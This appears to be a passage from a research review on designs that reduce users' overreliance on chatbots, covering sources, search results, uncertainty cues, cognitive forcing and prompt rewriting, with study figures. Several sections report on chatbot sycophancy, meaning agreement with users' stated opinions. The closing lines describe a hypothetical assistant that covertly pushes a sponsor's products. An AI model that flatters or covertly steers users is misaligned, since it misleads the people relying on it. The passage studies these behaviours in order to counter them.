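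Some researchers object that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could hurt the people the reminders are meant to protect. Many users of companion apps already know this, and some confide in the companion precisely because it isn't human and won't gossip or think less of them. An isolated person who is reminded every three hours that their main source of comfort is not a person may feel lonelier but no less attached to it.

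Evidence on what warnings can achieve is thin. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI-written replies helped people feel heard, but less so when labelled as AI. In Ibrahim's own experiment, the AI label did not detectably change how understood or cared for people felt. But the researchers recruited people who had been in a quarrel, not people who were lonely, and each participant had only one short conversation. A daily user with few friends might react differently after many reminders.

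## Designs that help users judge an answer

An explanation, a link to a source or an expression of doubt can change from one answer to the next, unlike a general warning. If it differs between right and wrong answers, it could help users reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. In experiments, good sources and search results have come closest to doing this. Several other designs mostly raise or lower trust in every answer.

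### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help users judge an answer because it gives them steps to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI that was wrong on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

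| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages people's accuracy on questions where Theta was right and where it was wrong. Without help they agreed more with its wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

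Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. People opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In written comments, 45 participants described overruling Theta because the sources contradicted it, but others took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

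The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Links to sources that are inaccurate or don't support the answer could make errors more believable to the majority who never open them.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its wrong answers. For example, it said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictions like this than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. Still, software that highlights contradictions could help users see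 which answers to check.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates answers to problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

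| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw the answer alone, and the full reasoning gave a slightly higher d′ than the two-sided explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54 to 47 percent could easily be due to chance. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a larger test.

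The study also suggests that people are poor judges of which explanations help them. Participants called the one-sided explanation helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning 57 percent of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they judged 67 percent correctly.

Explanations probably help users most when they make an answer easy to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a tenant who asks about a notice period can check an answer that quotes the clause in the lease much faster than one that gives a page of fluent reasoning about tenancy law.

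### Search results beside the answer

Showing search results beside an answer saves users from having to look for evidence. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans rate the accuracy of nine chatbot answers. Three were true, three contained small inventions and three contained large ones. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results beside each answer, and a third group had to run a search themselves, with a query already filled in.

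| Average rating (1–5) | Answer only | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small inventions | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Large inventions | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| The AI system overall | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Whether people were given search results or searched for themselves, they rated false answers lower without rating true ones lower. Supplied results reduced the rating of small inventions by 0.29 points, nearly twice as much as the warning in the team's earlier experiment, although the two experiments used different questions and models. People rated true answers higher only when they did their own searches. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious of an AI system that presents evidence for its own claims.

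Even with search results, people rated the small inventions above the middle of the scale. The conditions also favoured searching, since about nine in ten results pages contained a correct answer, whereas the search results in Yazan's study were confusing. The own-search group had to upload a screenshot to prove they had searched, so the experiment shows how searching can help people who do it, but not how many would search unasked.

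People who saw search results caught more of the system's errors but liked the system less (last row of the table), which is a problem for developers.

### Expressing doubt

A chatbot could also tell users how likely each answer is to be right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read as its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that this confidence, which readers don't see, separates right answers from wrong ones better than readers do. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers who saw only the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

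Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording, starting answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in answers that sounded surer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, readers' confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so no participant had used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

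However, participants' own answers did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. An expression of doubt doesn't supply the right answer, although outside an experiment it could prompt someone to look it up.

A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) stresses that confidence scores can match a model's average error rate without showing which answers are wrong. In its example, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time could cut its error rate to 5 percent by answering only when confident, but it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold at least 38 right ones to remove about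 23 wrong ones. If the model instead gave the withheld answers and marked them as doubtful, most of the marked answers would be right, and users might learn to ignore the mark.

A chatbot that expresses doubt about everything works much like a general warning, because users still can't tell which answers are wrong. Li and colleagues tested such a chatbot with learners in their 2026 study. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and some learners seem to have stopped using the chatbot. In the same study, shorter replies helped learners spot logical fallacies but did not lead them to consult other resources more.

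Highlighting doubtful words is more precise in principle. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability. On difficult logic questions, the highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice people followed from 56 to 38 percent, but it also reduced the share of right advice they followed from 66 to 52 percent. People did not become significantly better at telling right advice from wrong, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A word can have a low probability simply because the model might have phrased something differently, so the marks may have drawn attention to harmless words. A plain reminder to verify worked better on these questions, but it did not significantly help people tell right advice from wrong when they estimated how many beans were in a jar.

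### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts people before they can accept a recommendation automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement may prompt them to look more closely.

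*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea into research on AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. The experiment tested three forcing designs. In the first, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The effects of the three designs did not differ significantly.

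| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but hardly changed the overall score. Because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that people with the forcing designs scored about five points lower when it was right. They also still scored well below people without AI on the meals it got wrong.

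The designs that best protected people from wrong suggestions got the least favourable ratings. They also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, which is a drawback if the second group needs more protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

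Tests with chatbots show similar trade-offs. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's advice, yet people given ordinary advice on the logic questions still followed it 56 percent of the time when it was wrong. Withholding the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the AI's reasoning, reduced this to 37 percent on the logic questions without significantly improving overall discernment. On the bean-counting task, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone, and many seem to have ignored it to avoid the arithmetic.

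In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six ways of slowing down a chatbot during short writing tasks. One required users to draft their own reply before seeing the chatbot's. Another blurred the chatbot's text unless the user held down four keys at once. All six increased people's workload, the time they took and their sense that the writing was their own. The study did not measure whether people caught more errors, and holding down four keys may distract users from the text.

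Making users answer first could backfire with a sycophantic chatbot. If the chatbot sees the user's draft, it can agree with it, and the user may then take the agreement as independent confirmation. Buçinca's study did not test this risk, because its simulated AI gave the same suggestion whatever the participant had chosen. A chatbot design that makes users answer first should therefore hide their answer from the model until it has produced its own.

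### Changing the model

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how strongly models respond to a user's stated opinion. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers and turned each into statements of varying certainty. They sent all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models grade the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements showed more, especially when the user claimed to be convinced. The gap between questions and other inputs was 24 percentage points, though part of it may come from the grading, since a reply to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with.

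This suggested a remedy in which the system rewrites a user's statement as a question before answering it. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" The researchers compared this with telling the model not to be sycophantic.

| How the system handled a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
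| Repeated it, then replied | 1.13 |
| Repeated it, then replied "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question, then replied | 0.16 |
| Had a separate model turn it into a question first | −0.55 |

(These are estimates on a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic and zero is the average of all conditions. They show which methods worked better, not how many points each removed.)

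Rewriting the user's message works even if the user notices nothing, because it changes the reply before they read it. Having a separate model do the rewriting may work best, because the model that answers then never receives an opinion to agree with. Users can get some of the benefit themselves by asking questions instead of stating beliefs, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary recommends, but they have to know about the problem and remember the advice.

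Rewriting users' statements as questions has had only limited testing. Most replies scored low to begin with (the median was 1 out of 15), and each conversation consisted of a single message written by an AI model. Dubois and colleagues caution that rewriting could subtly change what a user meant. It would probably also help less with personal quarrels, because even if a system turns "I was right to skip my sister's wedding" into a question, the model still has only the user's account.

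Developers can also change a model through training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that extra training on artificially generated examples made models less likely to repeat a user's opinion. It also stopped them from agreeing when a user endorsed a sum that the models could otherwise recognise as wrong.

The main objection is that a company that removed flattery from its model could lose customers to one that didn't. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, and they warn that this gives developers a reason to keep the flattery. Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot scored lower than the flattering versions for respect and trust, which suggests that the concern is reasonable.

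But developers may lose less by reducing sycophancy than this implies. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and Bo's students gave similar ratings to an agreeable chatbot and a correcting one. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, so developers can reduce sycophancy despite the incentive to keep it. A plaintiff alleging a design defect could also cite a cheap remedy as the reasonable alternative design.

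Manipulation is harder to remove with such designs when the company wants it. A shopping assistant with a secret sponsor could give accurate sources and a clear explanation for recommending the sponsor's shoes. Its operator could remove the hidden aim at any time, but would lose the sponsor's money.
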